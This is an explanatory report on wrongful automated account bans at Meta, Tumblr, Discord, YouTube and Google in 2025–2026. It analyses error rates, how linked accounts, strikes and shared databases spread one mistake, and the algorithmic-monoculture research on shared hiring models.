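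Counting groups also understates the harm, because each suspension shuts out every member. The same effect occurred on a larger scale in the Philippines on 10 March 2026, when users found that they couldn't reach the blogging platform Tumblr. A government agency had been blocking illegal gambling sites, and it preliminarily attributed the outage to a glitch that had flagged Tumblr and 17 other legitimate domains, according to PhilSTAR Life's *Tumblr blackout in PH caused by system error* (2026). That counts as 18 errors, but every user of those sites in the country could have lost access.

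X was more specific about the cause of its own wave of suspensions that month. Roboin's *A summary of the X account ban wave in March 2026* (2026) reports that Nikita Bier, the company's head of product, said a spam filter had tagged legitimate accounts as spam. By that account, the cause was a classifier error. Bier also said that X had restored 99% of the accounts it suspended by mistake, but without the total, we can't tell how many were still suspended. If X had wrongly suspended 100,000 accounts, for example, the remaining 1% would be 1,000.

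### Tumblr's bans and the trans community

On 18 March 2026, Tumblr's automated system banned dozens of accounts in a single afternoon. *An automated moderation error left Tumblr users panicked* (Bonifield, 2026) reports users saying that the bans seemed to fall disproportionately on trans women, many of whom were given no specific reason. Some users' notices mentioned an "internally-generated report" and the possible use of automation.

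Chenda Ngak, head of communications at Tumblr's owner, Automattic, confirmed that the system had wrongly flagged several users, "including, but not limited to, members of the trans community". Automattic switched the system off and restored those users. Ngak put the number of affected accounts at "sub-200" and said there was no evidence that trans users were disproportionately affected. Ngak also rejected some users' suspicion that they were flagged in retaliation for complaining about a recent change to reblogging, Tumblr's method of sharing posts.

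The company's denial and the users' complaint may concern different groups of accounts. Ngak's figure covers all the affected accounts. Automattic called many of the bans mistakes but didn't specify how many. Suppose the system banned 180 accounts, 130 belonging to spammers and 50 to innocent users, and 25 of the innocent users were trans. Trans users would then make up about 14% of all the bans but half of the wrongful ones. The second percentage would show whether the system misjudged trans users more often.

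Even with that percentage, an auditor would need to know how many of Tumblr's users are trans, and the company may have no record of that. "No evidence" could therefore mean that Automattic checked and found no difference, or that it lacked the data to check. The users' impression is also uncertain, because people in a close community hear about one another's bans, and a wave of bans that affected everyone equally could still seem concentrated on their friends.

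Tumblr's history makes the complaint more plausible. When the platform banned adult content in 2018, under its previous owner, Verizon, its automated moderation was often inaccurate and reportedly affected LGBTQ+ posts disproportionately. A 2022 settlement with New York City's Commission on Human Rights required Tumblr to have its moderation algorithms reviewed and to change its appeals process. Bonifield also writes that Automattic moved most of Tumblr's staff elsewhere in 2023 but left the support, safety and moderation staff in place.

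Automattic's description suggests a classifier error, because the system flagged people who had done nothing wrong. The error occurred while the company was adapting its systems to stop "bad actors", so a recent change may have caused it. Automattic's *Digital Services Act* page describes Tumblr's moderation as a mixture of automated processes and human judgement, but it doesn't establish whether a person approved any of these bans. If moderators did approve them, they made the same mistake as the software.

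Switching off the system stopped further wrongful bans quickly, but it also stopped any correct ones. A platform can do without a specialised filter for a few days, but it would be much harder to switch off a single model that handles most enforcement.

### What the incidents share and what remains undisclosed

The table covers the incidents at Meta, Discord and Tumblr. "Not disclosed" means that the company's public explanation leaves the point out.

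| Incident | What failed | Why human review did not prevent the harm | Known scale | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian cartoon, 2022 | A human label in a matching bank | Appeals restored posts but left the bank entry in place | 215 appeals; total removals not disclosed | At least a month |
| Facebook groups, June 2025 | A "technical error" | Not disclosed | Press counts from 50 to more than 10,000 groups | About a week |
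| Meta's bug, late 2025 | An unspecified bug | Not disclosed | False positives more than doubled | "Very brief" |
| Tumblr, March 2026 | An automated flagging system | Not disclosed | An unknown share of fewer than 200 accounts | Two days at most |
| Discord, May–July 2026 | Similarity matching and a bug in the penalty code | Staff cleared accounts, but the bans stayed | About 8,400 accounts | Up to about two months |

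In the Colombian and Discord cases, which have the fullest explanations, reviewers mostly reached the right answer, but the system did not use it properly. More reviewers would have produced more right answers, but they would not have removed the cartoon from the bank or lifted Discord's bans. These cases suggest that, contrary to a common assumption, putting a person in the process is not enough to stop a machine's mistakes. That person also needs the power to reverse the penalty and a way to get the underlying fault repaired.

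Outsiders played a large part in exposing most of these faults. Discord responded after users complained in public, Tumblr's users contacted journalists, and the Colombian image stayed in the bank until the Oversight Board intervened. The exception is Meta's bug of late 2025, which the public knows about only because Meta chose to mention it. Relying on outsiders probably skews the list of known incidents towards those whose victims could recognise a pattern. A fault that removes 50,000 unrelated posts in a dozen languages may be larger than any of these, yet leave each author thinking the removal was an isolated mistake.

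The public record also depends heavily on what companies choose to publish. The AI Incident Database, an independent catalogue of failures, has two reports in its entry on Discord, *Incident 1585* (2026), and one of them is the company's own statement. Discord gave a count and approximate dates but did not disclose how many images its software matched over the same period, so outsiders cannot calculate the precision of its matching. Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, so 8,400 bans amount to about one user in 24,000. That small share doesn't show that the matching was accurate, because it would be the same whether 1% or 90% of the matches were false.

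Researchers would need a dated count of wrongful actions for each cause, including faults that never reached the news, to estimate how often common faults occur and how large they get. Companies have good reason to keep some technical details private, because spammers and abusers could use them to avoid detection. That reason doesn't apply to the number of people affected, the start and end dates, or whether a person approved the penalties. In the Colombian case, Meta objected that the number of removals would give a misleading impression of its matching system. It could have addressed this by publishing the number alongside the total removals from the same bank and the share that were correct.

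## What the Meta account bans of 2025 and 2026 show

Around the end of May 2025, Facebook and Instagram users in several countries began complaining that Meta had banned them for offences they hadn't committed, in many cases child sexual exploitation. The complaints have continued for well over a year. Discord eventually explained and counted its wrongful bans, but Meta has done neither for these accounts. Outsiders still don't know whether Meta made more mistakes than usual or people had started to notice the usual number.

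### Complaints from June 2025 to October 2026

In June 2025, TechCentral.ie's *Instagram users complain of massive bans* reported that users worldwide had been losing their accounts since the start of the month. Users blamed a new AI system, although nobody outside Meta knew whether one existed. On 2 July, Meta told a children's intensive care nurse in California that it had disabled her account for child sexual exploitation, according to a local television report in the AI Incident Database. *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a beautician in Australia who posted a video of herself with her daughter and then lost the business account she had built over nine years. Meta restored the account and apologised after ABC News asked about the case.

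By August, more than 500 people had contacted the BBC. BBC News' *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes a 21-year-old woman in Texas whom Meta had accused of child sexual exploitation. She suspected that the software had misjudged a picture of her and a friend, also 21, in bikini tops. Meta restored her account about seven hours after the BBC raised her case. A man with stage four lung cancer lost access to his support groups for 12 days over an alleged breach of Meta's cybersecurity rules.

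In May, Meta banned a former London teacher, whom the BBC calls Ryan, for child sexual exploitation. The BBC understands that a human moderator reviewed and upheld the decision in June. At the end of July, Meta restored the account and told him, "We're sorry we've got this wrong." Hours after the BBC asked about his case, Meta banned him from Instagram again, and this time from Facebook too.

The *New York Times* published its own investigation on 21 July 2026. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes one of its cases, a couple in Portugal who taught English to nearly a million followers. Meta accused them of fraud and deception and rejected their appeal a week later. By then, more than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have people review appeals. *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts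 are baffling* (Bell, 2026) reports that the board had also raised "due process concerns" about account bans in June.

The OECD's *AI Glitch on Instagram Leads to Mass Account Deletions in Iraq* describes dozens more wrongful deletions there. In September, Toronto resident Jasmine Ault lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts. SmarterArticles, citing CBC News, writes that Meta closed her appeal within minutes.

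In October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) reports that Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day, Meta said its security systems had reacted to an AI tool that was reading profiles and posts in intense bursts.

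These cases establish that Meta banned innocent people, sometimes over one of the most serious accusations it can make, and that its appeals process failed to clear some of them. Meta's apologies to Ryan and the beautician leave little doubt about that. But the cases don't show how common these mistakes were. Reporters tend to pick the complaints that look strongest, so we can't infer much about Meta's other bans from a high rate of reversals among those cases.

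### Meta's replies

Meta acknowledged the error that affected Facebook groups in June 2025 but denied any wider problem on Facebook or Instagram. It refused to comment on the BBC's cases but often reversed the bans. That August, Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that US enforcement mistakes had fallen by more than 75% since its January reforms began, a period that includes the weeks when the complaints started.

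Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts repeated to the *New York Times* that the company's new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than people. He also said that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper raised. Notebookcheck reports that, according to Meta, people handle decisions of this kind.

All of these statements could be true even if wrongful bans had surged. Meta's error measures cover content rather than accounts, so they could improve while wrongful bans increased. The 13% figure compares the new tools with people, so it doesn't show whether the older tools had got worse. If older tools banned the five accounts, the new ones did not cause those bans, but the owners still lost their accounts.

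Roberts's point about older tools probably applies to most of the 2025 bans too, because Meta announced its "AI-first" plan only in March 2026. Users who blame AI could still be right, since the older tools include classifiers. Better language models would be a reason to expect fewer mistakes in future, but they can't explain what happened in June 2025.

### How a steady error rate produces thousands of complaints

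Meta terminates so many accounts that even a very low error rate would affect thousands of people. The table uses figures for the European Union from Meta's *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025), which covers January to June 2025. The third row is the totals minus the figures for the two named rules.

| Rule | Accounts terminated | Terminated by automation | Appeals | Accounts restored after appeal | Restored as a share of appeals |
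|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account integrity | 37.2 million | 99% | 8.5 million | 2.9 million | 34% |
| Fraud and deception | 171,000 | 94% | 89,000 | 45,000 | 50% |
| All other rules | 6.4 million | 51% | 3.3 million | 1.7 million | 51% |
| Total | 43.7 million | 92% | 11.9 million | 4.6 million | 39% |

If 99.9% of these terminations were correct, the other 0.1% would be about 44,000 wrongly banned accounts in six months, or 240 a day, on one platform in one region. If 99% were correct, there would be about 437,000 wrongly banned accounts, or 2,400 a day. At either rate, the BBC could have received 500 complaints without any surge in wrongful bans.

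Meta restored an average of about 25,000 Instagram accounts a day in the EU after appeals. The petition's 60,000 signatures, collected worldwide over more than a year, equal less than two and a half days of those restorations. Some restorations don't correct a mistake, as Meta points out, and some are of accounts it terminated in an earlier period. But unless nearly all of them fall into those groups, wrongful terminations are a large and routine problem, even if Meta is right that nothing unusual happened in June 2025.

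Half of the appeals in the third row succeeded, although only about half of its terminations were automated. If the table includes bans for child sexual exploitation, they belong in this row, because Meta doesn't list them separately. This row is the least reliable. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) found that the categories in Instagram's earlier reports on removed posts did not add up to the stated totals, and that Meta did not clearly define what else the totals included.

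Publicity could explain why complaints rose in June 2025, even if the error rate was steady. Suppose Meta wrongly bans 1,000 people a day and one in a thousand of them contacts a journalist, which produces one complaint a day. A prominent news story might raise that share to one in a hundred, which would produce ten complaints a day. There would also be ten if the share stayed the same but wrongful bans rose to 10,000 a day.

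The petition's growth is just as hard to interpret. It had about 25,500 signatures in early July 2025 and 36,000 by August, and then gained an average of about 2,200 a month until July 2026. Growth could have slowed because a surge in bans had ended or because news coverage had declined. People can also sign without having lost an account.

The dates of the bans would be more informative than the dates of the complaints. If publicity caused the rise in complaints, many people who complained in July would have lost their accounts months earlier, whereas a fault would have produced bans clustered around a few days. The BBC's published cases include bans from April, May and late June, under at least three rules. That looks more like ordinary errors than a single fault, but a few selected cases aren't enough to tell. The BBC could test this by sorting its 500 complaints by ban date and rule,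 although people banned long ago may have given up without writing in.

A surge remains plausible because users in several countries reported the same unusual accusation within weeks of one another, and in the same month Meta confirmed a fault in the related system that suspended Facebook groups.

### How to tell a surge from a steady rate

Three kinds of internal data would separate the two explanations.

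| Evidence | Steady error rate | Surge caused by a fault | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily bans under each rule | No sudden change | A jump that starts on a particular day | A wave of real abuse also raises the count |
| Overturn rate by rule and model version | Similar before and after each update | A jump for one rule or version | Publicity changes who appeals |
| Random audits of each week's bans | A stable share of wrongful bans | A higher share in the affected weeks | Auditors may repeat the original mistake |

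Daily counts have to be broken down by rule, because a surge in wrongful bans under one rule may barely change the total. Meta terminated an average of about 242,000 Instagram accounts a day in the EU. If wrongful bans for child exploitation rose from 100 a day to 1,000, the total would rise by less than 0.4%, but the count for that rule would nearly double if it were normally 1,000 a day.

Overturn rates are most useful when a platform runs two versions of a model at the same time and assigns cases to them at random. Suppose each version bans 10,000 accounts in a week, and appeals reverse 200 of the old version's bans and 900 of the new version's. Publicity could not explain the gap, because users who don't know which version banned them have no reason to appeal one version's bans more often.

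Random audits don't depend on who appeals, because staff recheck a sample of all bans. In a weekly sample of 2,000 bans, an error rate of 2% would usually produce about 40 wrongful bans, give or take a dozen. A rise to 6% would produce about 120, far outside that range. But the auditors would need to judge the cases independently. If the moderator who upheld Ryan's ban had also audited it, they would have counted it as correct.

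Meta already collects much of this data. According to its Instagram report, it tests new tools by logging what they would do, and only then lets them act. After launch, staff monitor the number of enforcement actions, the number of appeals and the share that succeed, and engineers may investigate abnormal figures. Meta also audits random samples of decisions by its software and its reviewers. It could probably say, without collecting anything new, whether wrongful bans surged in June 2025.

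Outsiders can attempt part of the test with a public EU database, where platforms must submit a statement of reasons for each moderation decision. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) plots the submissions by day. Facebook and Instagram submitted none for two days at the end of July 2025 and caught up on 1 August. Anyone who counted by submission date would see a lull and then a spike, even if Meta had banned the same number of people every day. Researchers can avoid that error by using the date of each decision. However, Sekwenz and colleagues found major discrepancies between the database and two of Instagram's earlier reports, one of which listed nearly 18 million account terminations.

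Independent review has produced even less evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms, received more than 14,000 requests to review account suspensions between June 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). More than 5,000 fell within its remit, but platforms supplied the relevant content in fewer than 150 of those. Meta did so in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 cases, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline.

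The centre disagreed with 35% of the suspensions for which it could see the content, including 25 of 56 on Facebook and 6 of 20 on Instagram. Those numbers are too small to show a trend, and they cover only people who chose to appeal. The centre also excludes disputes about child sexual abuse material and hacked accounts, so its decisions provide almost no evidence about the accusations that caused the most distress.

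### Hacked accounts, false reports and campaigns against abuse

A hacker can get an innocent person banned even when the classifier works correctly. Constantin reports that Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. If the hackers posted such material, Meta's software classified it correctly but penalised the wrong person, and a more accurate classifier would not have helped her. Ault also suspects an attempted hack, because she found a record of suspicious logins from shortly before her ban, but Meta has not confirmed it.

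Hacking could also cause a surge in bans. In May 2026, hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. That attack came too late to explain the complaints of 2025, but a similar one could lead to thousands of bans within days. Meta could check for this by comparing the dates of the bans with the dates of password, device and location changes on the same accounts.

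In the Iraqi case, the OECD's AI-written summary suggests that Instagram's software acted on false or malicious reports without enough human oversight. People can organise such reports to silence an opponent or a business rival. The summary calls the reports only "potentially" false and gives no evidence that anyone coordinated them. Meta could check whether each account received a burst of reports before its ban, especially from people who had never interacted with the owner. Coordinated reporting is a better explanation for dozens of bans in one country than for similar complaints on several continents.

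A deliberate campaign against abuse can increase wrongful bans without making the system less accurate. In July 2025, Meta announced that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children. If 99% of those removals were correct, the campaign wrongly penalised about 6,350 people. Daily ban counts would jump, but random audits would show the same error rate as before. Campaigns against spam and fraud can be even larger. The Independent's *Facebook deletes millions of accounts in ‘heartbreaking’ purge* reports that Facebook deleted more than 10 million accounts in the first half of 2025, and some users said the purge had wrongly caught them. The OECD's *Meta's AI-Driven Account Purge Causes Mass Suspensions and Follower Losses* (2026) describes similar complaints, mainly from Taiwan, during a campaign against fake and under-age accounts in May 2026.

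Meta has strong reasons to run these campaigns. It says its platforms sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house for such cases in the last quarter of 2025. But Meta hasn't published how many wrongful bans it would accept in return for stricter enforcement.

Rule changes are a weaker explanation. Meta amended its child sexual exploitation policy three times in the summer of 2025, all on or after 17 July, weeks after the complaints began. The changes could have affected later bans, including Ryan's second one, but not those in May and June.

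### What only Meta can answer

Meta has not said whether the fault that suspended Facebook groups also affected individual accounts. It also has not published daily counts of bans for child sexual exploitation in mid-2025, the tool and version behind each ban, or the share of bans that followed a hack, a burst of reports or a planned campaign. The Oversight Board asked Meta to publish account restrictions by reason, region and country. Meta marks that recommendation as complete and points to its EU reports, which give half-yearly totals for the EU alone.

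Regulators and courts can demand more information from Meta than journalists can. South Korea's communications regulator asked Meta for a written explanation in July 2025, and Meta's Korean office apologised for users' "frustration". In October 2026, Brazil's electoral court gave Meta 24 hours to prove that it had not restricted either presidential candidate, after President Lula's campaign accused it of bias. Meta blamed technical errors, but electoral prosecutors replied that the errors had differed between the candidates. A fault can affect one group more than another by accident, so uneven errors don't prove bias. To distinguish bias from accident, the court would need Meta to disclose what failed and which accounts were affected.

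## How a wrongful ban spreads to other accounts and services

Some of the people in the Meta cases, including Jasmine Ault and Ryan, lost their Facebook and Instagram accounts together. A single wrong decision can cause this, because platforms deliberately connect their decisions so that a ban on one account leads to bans on others.

### Linked accounts

Platforms link accounts to stop banned people, such as scammers, from carrying on with a second account. YouTube forbids anyone whose channel it has terminated from using, owning or creating another, according to its help page *Channel or account terminations*. The ban also covers any channel in which the person is "repeatedly or prominently featured", which could belong to someone else.

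To enforce such a rule, a platform has to infer which accounts have the same owner. It might compare email addresses, phone numbers, devices or internet connections. Any of these can produce a false match, since relatives share tablets and phone companies reassign old numbers.

When a platform also removes linked accounts, they can far outnumber the accounts that prompted the search for them. Meta's *Expanding Teen Account Protections and Child Safety Features* (2025) reports that Meta removed 635,000 accounts in its campaign against child exploitation. Nearly 135,000 were Instagram accounts that had left sexualised comments on, or requested sexual images from, adult-run accounts featuring children under 13. The other 500,000 were Facebook and Instagram accounts linked to those accounts, about 3.7 for each one.

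Nothing in Meta's announcement suggests that these removals were wrong, and people who exploit children may well run several accounts. But at that ratio, one mistaken removal could lead to several more. If 1% of the original removals were mistaken, and those accounts had the average number of links, about 6,350 accounts would be wrongly banned, including the original 1,350. False links would add to the total even where the first ban was correct. If 1% of the links joined strangers, they would add about 5,000 wrongful bans.

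YouTube made mistakes of this second kind in November 2025. It terminated a Japanese channel for copyright strikes, the formal warnings that count towards a ban. It then terminated "Andrew", the second channel of a Windows enthusiast known as Enderman, for being linked to the Japanese one. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), YouTube also warned him that his main channel would be terminated unless the linked channel was reinstated. The main channel, which had over 350,000 subscribers, disappeared soon afterwards.

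Enderman had no connection with the Japanese channel, but he did own both of the channels he lost, so only the first link was false. A reviewer who checked only whether Enderman owned "Andrew" would have found nothing wrong with the second termination. After the warning, his main channel apparently depended on whether a stranger could overturn a copyright ban.

Other people also lost their channels because of the same Japanese channel. SlashGear's *A Popular Tech YouTuber Was Banned* names Scrachit Gaming, which had 402,000 subscribers. YouTube restored it the day its owner complained publicly. Enderman had his channel back by 5 November.

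YouTube's explanation leaves the cause unclear. It's FOSS's *YouTube’s AI is Breaking the Creator Ecosystem*, an opinion column, reports that YouTube denied that automation was responsible. On 13 November, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, YouTube stated that it had no bugs or known issues and that it uses both automation and people to find related channels. It had just reviewed hundreds of terminations that users had complained about and overturned only a handful. But the review began after YouTube restored Enderman's channel, so the handful may not include the terminations based on false links. If both of YouTube's statements are accurate, people most likely approved a false link, perhaps one that software had suggested.

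A correct link between accounts can also lead to a wrongful ban. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube AI Enforcement Questioned As Channels Get Restored* describes a creator with more than 100,000 subscribers who lost a channel over a comment they had posted from a different account at age 13. YouTube apologised and called the ban a mistake.

Platforms can also connect people who only reacted to the same post. Schneider (2025), in *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts*, reports that Meta changed its rules in July 2025 to let it disable accounts for liking or saving child abuse content. Previously, the guidelines mentioned only restrictions on certain features. The change makes it easier to act against people who collect such material without posting any. But if Meta mislabelled a family's beach photo, relatives who had liked it could also lose their accounts, though this kind of spread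 has not been documented.

### One wrong flag and four accounts

Suppose a platform's software wrongly flags a holiday photo on Ana's personal account, and the platform bans her. It then bans her old account and her bakery's account, because she registered all three with the same email address. The bakery's three employees depend on orders that arrive through its account. The platform also bans her flatmate Ben, because he sometimes logs in on her tablet.

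| Measure | Count | Who or what it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgements about content | 1 | The holiday photo |
| False links | 1 | Ana and Ben treated as one person |
| Wrongful bans | 4 | Ana's three accounts and Ben's |
| People who lost an account | 2 | Ana and Ben |
| People harmed | 5 | Ana, Ben and the three employees |

A content-based error measure, such as Meta's precision, would count one mistake here. Counting bans would give four, which is more than the number of people banned but fewer than the number harmed. If Ben's account had also belonged to Ana, there would still be four wrongful bans but only one banned person.

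Each separate mistake also needs its own correction. Correcting the label on the photo removes the reason for all four bans, but the platform can restore the accounts only if it has recorded which bans depended on that label. It also has to delete the false link between Ben and Ana. Otherwise, Ben could lose his account again the next time the platform bans Ana, even if that ban is justified.

Linking accounts makes the number of wrongful bans less predictable, but usually by much less than a shared fault does. If wrongful bans always came in groups of four, the variance formula would give a multiplier of 1 + 3 × 1 = 4, so the standard deviation would be twice that of the same number of independent errors. The YouTube case was more dangerous because one terminated channel was linked to several strangers. Most people own only a few accounts, but there is no natural limit to how many strangers'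 accounts can be falsely linked to one channel.

### Strikes that add up

Many platforms record a strike for each violation and ban an account after several, which spares people who break a rule only once. At YouTube, three copyright strikes can end a channel and any channels linked to it. A wrongful strike counts as much as a deserved one until someone cancels it, so a user with two deserved strikes can lose an account because of a single error.

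The risk of a ban rises faster than the error rate. Suppose three strikes lead to a ban, and someone posts 200 harmless videos within the period when strikes count. If each video has an independent 0.2% chance of a wrongful strike, the chance of a ban is about 0.8%. If the software misreads that person's dialect or subject twice as often, the chance rises to about 4.7%, or about six times as high. If appeals promptly cancelled half of the wrongful strikes at the lower error rate, the chance would fall to about 0.1%.

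Users can lose that protection by accident. According to YouTube's *Appeal a Community Guidelines strike or video removal*, deleting a video leaves the strike in place and ends the right to appeal again, so a cautious user who deletes a harmless video loses a chance to have the wrongful strike cancelled.

Meta lets users clear a first strike by completing a short course on its rules, if the violation wasn't severe. Meta reported that the course removed over two million strikes in three months of early 2025, and that nearly half of the users who responded to a question about it said they had not known the rule they broke. The course probably prevents some wrongful bans, because it clears mistaken strikes along with deserved ones. But it doesn't identify which strikes were mistaken, so those errors can be missing from Meta's count of reversed decisions.

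Wrongful strikes are documented, as in the case of the Colombian police cartoon. It is less clear how often they add up to a ban, because finding out would require a platform to publish the history behind each ban. The evidence shows only that wrongful strikes can lead to a ban, though at this scale they very likely sometimes do.

### One login for many products

On 28 November 2026, developer Noah Dunnagan posted that Google had disabled his account. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Dunnagan had been completing an identity check for Antigravity, Google's AI coding app. Millions of people saw the post, and Google restored the account within a day. Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part", attributed it to automated systems that look for hijacked or abusive accounts, and denied that it was related to his use of AI.

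Linking Dunnagan's account to others may have contributed to the wrongful ban. According to TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026), Google had told him that a bot appeared to have created or used his account alongside several others.

A Google login gives access to email, photos, stored files and other products, so one wrong decision can shut a person out of all of them. Blocking the whole account makes sense when Google suspects a hijacking, because a thief with the password could still reach the photos and files if Google blocked only the email. But when users misuse Antigravity or Gemini, Google's AI model, the company says it normally warns them and then disables only that service.

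The harm can also extend beyond Google, because many people need their Gmail address to reset passwords on other services. Dunnagan was relatively lucky, because he had lost only a secondary account and a Google DeepMind employee noticed his case and promised to fix the problem. Google now plans to let more people recover suspended accounts by text message, which would help people without an audience if they still have the phone number.

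Another developer, Ed Andersen, described a different kind of spread the same weekend. He said Google froze his payments account after he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone. The freeze stopped his account with AdSense, Google's advertising service for publishers, which in turn suspended his YouTube channel from the programme that pays creators. He didn't say he had lost his whole Google account, although Sharma notes that this distinction was lost as people repeated the story. If he is right, each service stopped because it depended on the one before. Such links have an ordinary purpose, since Google needs a working payments account to pay a creator.

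### Labels that reach other organisations

Abuse images and the people who trade them move between platforms, so companies share information about both. A shared list of image fingerprints lets one company find copies of an image that another has already confirmed as abusive, without more people having to look at it. US companies also report suspected abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which forwards reports to the police. Google's *What is CSAM?* explains that a report may include the user's identity and the material itself.

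Google's *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* states that in one earlier half-year the company made over one million reports and suspended about 270,000 accounts. Google calls its false positive rate "incredibly low". Even if only one suspension in a thousand was wrong, about 270 innocent people would have lost their accounts over this accusation, and the police might have received some of their names.

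In February 2021, a San Francisco father identified only as Mark photographed his sick toddler for a doctor. Gizmodo reports that Google disabled his account two days later and sent the photos to NCMEC, which passed the case to the police. Officers obtained search warrants for his Google data. The investigation lasted nearly ten months, according to The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father*, and Mark lost his emails, contacts, family photos and phone plan.

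Google's accusation reached the police automatically. They cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account even after he sent it their finding that no crime had occurred. The digital rights group EFF describes a similar report against a father in Houston, whom the police also cleared.

Mark's photo was new, so a shared fingerprint list can't explain his case. A wrong entry in such a list could have the same effect as the Colombian cartoon at every company that used it, but this hasn't been documented. False positives could also spread through Lantern, a Tech Coalition programme through which Meta shared information about the accounts it removed in its 2025 campaign, but this hasn't been documented either. TechIssuesToday raised the concern but gave no example. The risk depends on whether the other companies investigate an account themselves or rely on Meta's judgement.

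Even a correct match can penalise someone who didn't know what they had. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes how Mark Russo lost access to his Google accounts for months after uploading a widely used AI training dataset. He didn't know it contained child sexual abuse material. Google's software identified the material correctly, but the match couldn't show whether Russo knew it was there. Other researchers who uploaded the same dataset could have faced the same accusation.

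### Past decisions as training data

A wrong decision can also affect people when it is used to train the next model. Platforms train classifiers on past decisions because they provide many labelled examples. Reviewers at YouTube and Meta help train their companies' automated systems. If a wrongful removal stays recorded as a violation, the next model may learn to remove similar posts.

Suppose 1,000 harmless posts contain a particular slang phrase. The current model wrongly removes 100 of them, and appeals restore ten. If the platform trains its next model only on removed posts and the results of appeals, 90 of the 100 examples containing the phrase will be wrongly labelled as violations. If the platform also includes the 900 posts it left up, labelled as harmless, the share labelled as violations falls from 90% to 9%.

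Re-uploaded videos could make the problem worse. YouTube says that when its software removes a copy of a video that reviewers have already judged, it gives the copy the same removal reason as the original where it can. This saves reviewers from judging the same video repeatedly, but one reviewer's mistake could then appear in the training data hundreds of times.

A high confidence threshold offers limited protection, because a model trained on many examples with the same wrong label may be highly confident in the wrong answer. YouTube, for example, says it relies on automation alone only when its systems have "a high degree of confidence".

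This feedback is possible, but neither company has published a measurement of how often old mistakes reappear in new models. To measure it, people who haven't seen the original decisions would have to relabel the cases, because a repeated mistake would count as correct under the old labels.

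## When one vendor's model judges the same person many times

A wrong ban can spread when one service passes its decision to another, but organisations that exchange nothing can also reach the same wrong decision if they bought their model from the same vendor. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Later work extends it to models that share parts, such as training data.

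Most of this research concerns hiring, where one vendor may screen applicants for hundreds of employers. The main worry is systemic rejection, in which every employer a person applies to rejects them.

### Two firms and one ranking

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own reviewers or with an algorithm available to both. The reviewers at the two firms make independent mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

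Suppose three candidates would be worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. The correct ranking is the most likely one, and each pair in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor, a standard assumption known as the Mallows model. If the factor is 2 for the reviewers and 2.2 for the algorithm, the reviewers put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

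| The firm uses | Rival uses its own reviewers | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reviewers | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| The algorithm | 64.1 | 61.9 |

Each firm gains by choosing the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both choose it, each averages 61.9, slightly less than the 62.1 they would average with their own reviewers. When the firms use separate reviewers, the second firm ranks the candidates afresh and may hire a strong one whom the first firm missed. A candidate who comes last in a shared ranking has no chance at either firm. The best candidate goes unhired 12.4% of the time under the shared ranking and 11.6% of the time under separate rankings.

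This loss occurs even without a bug or a bad update, but only if the algorithm is just a little better than the reviewers. If its factor were 2.5, the two hires would be worth 126.9 together, compared with 124.1 for separate reviewers.

The loss is also usually small. It is about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, and under another common model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm has no effect. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in a related hiring market. According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), results can improve drastically if firms take their rivals into account instead of all interviewing the same top scorers.

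### When an arbitrary rejection wrongs someone

These models measure how well employers do. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman ask what employers owe applicants. They start with a single employer who rejects people for a silly reason, such as not wearing purple shoelaces. They call a decision arbitrary if the method behind it serves the decision-maker's own aims badly. An employer who hires this way will probably get worse staff, but in their view he doesn't wrong the applicants, because nobody owes it to strangers to pursue his own interests efficiently. Rejecting someone because of race, however, would be wrong even if it served the employer's aims.

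Creel and Hellman reach a different conclusion when a whole industry rejects people for the same silly reason. Suppose the few graduates of one college in a vendor's training data all happened to be poor employees. A model could learn to reject everyone from that college, and if the whole industry used that model, a graduate would lose access to most of the jobs in the field. Creel and Hellman argue that excluding someone so widely needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule doesn't have one. Even an accurate rule may not be sufficiently justified, since its only justification is the benefit to the employer.

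The wrong is more serious when the person loses more opportunities or more important ones. Because the harm comes from repetition, Creel and Hellman would rather make the decisions less uniform, for instance by choosing at random among equally good models, than try to remove every arbitrary rule.

### The reply that the number of jobs is fixed

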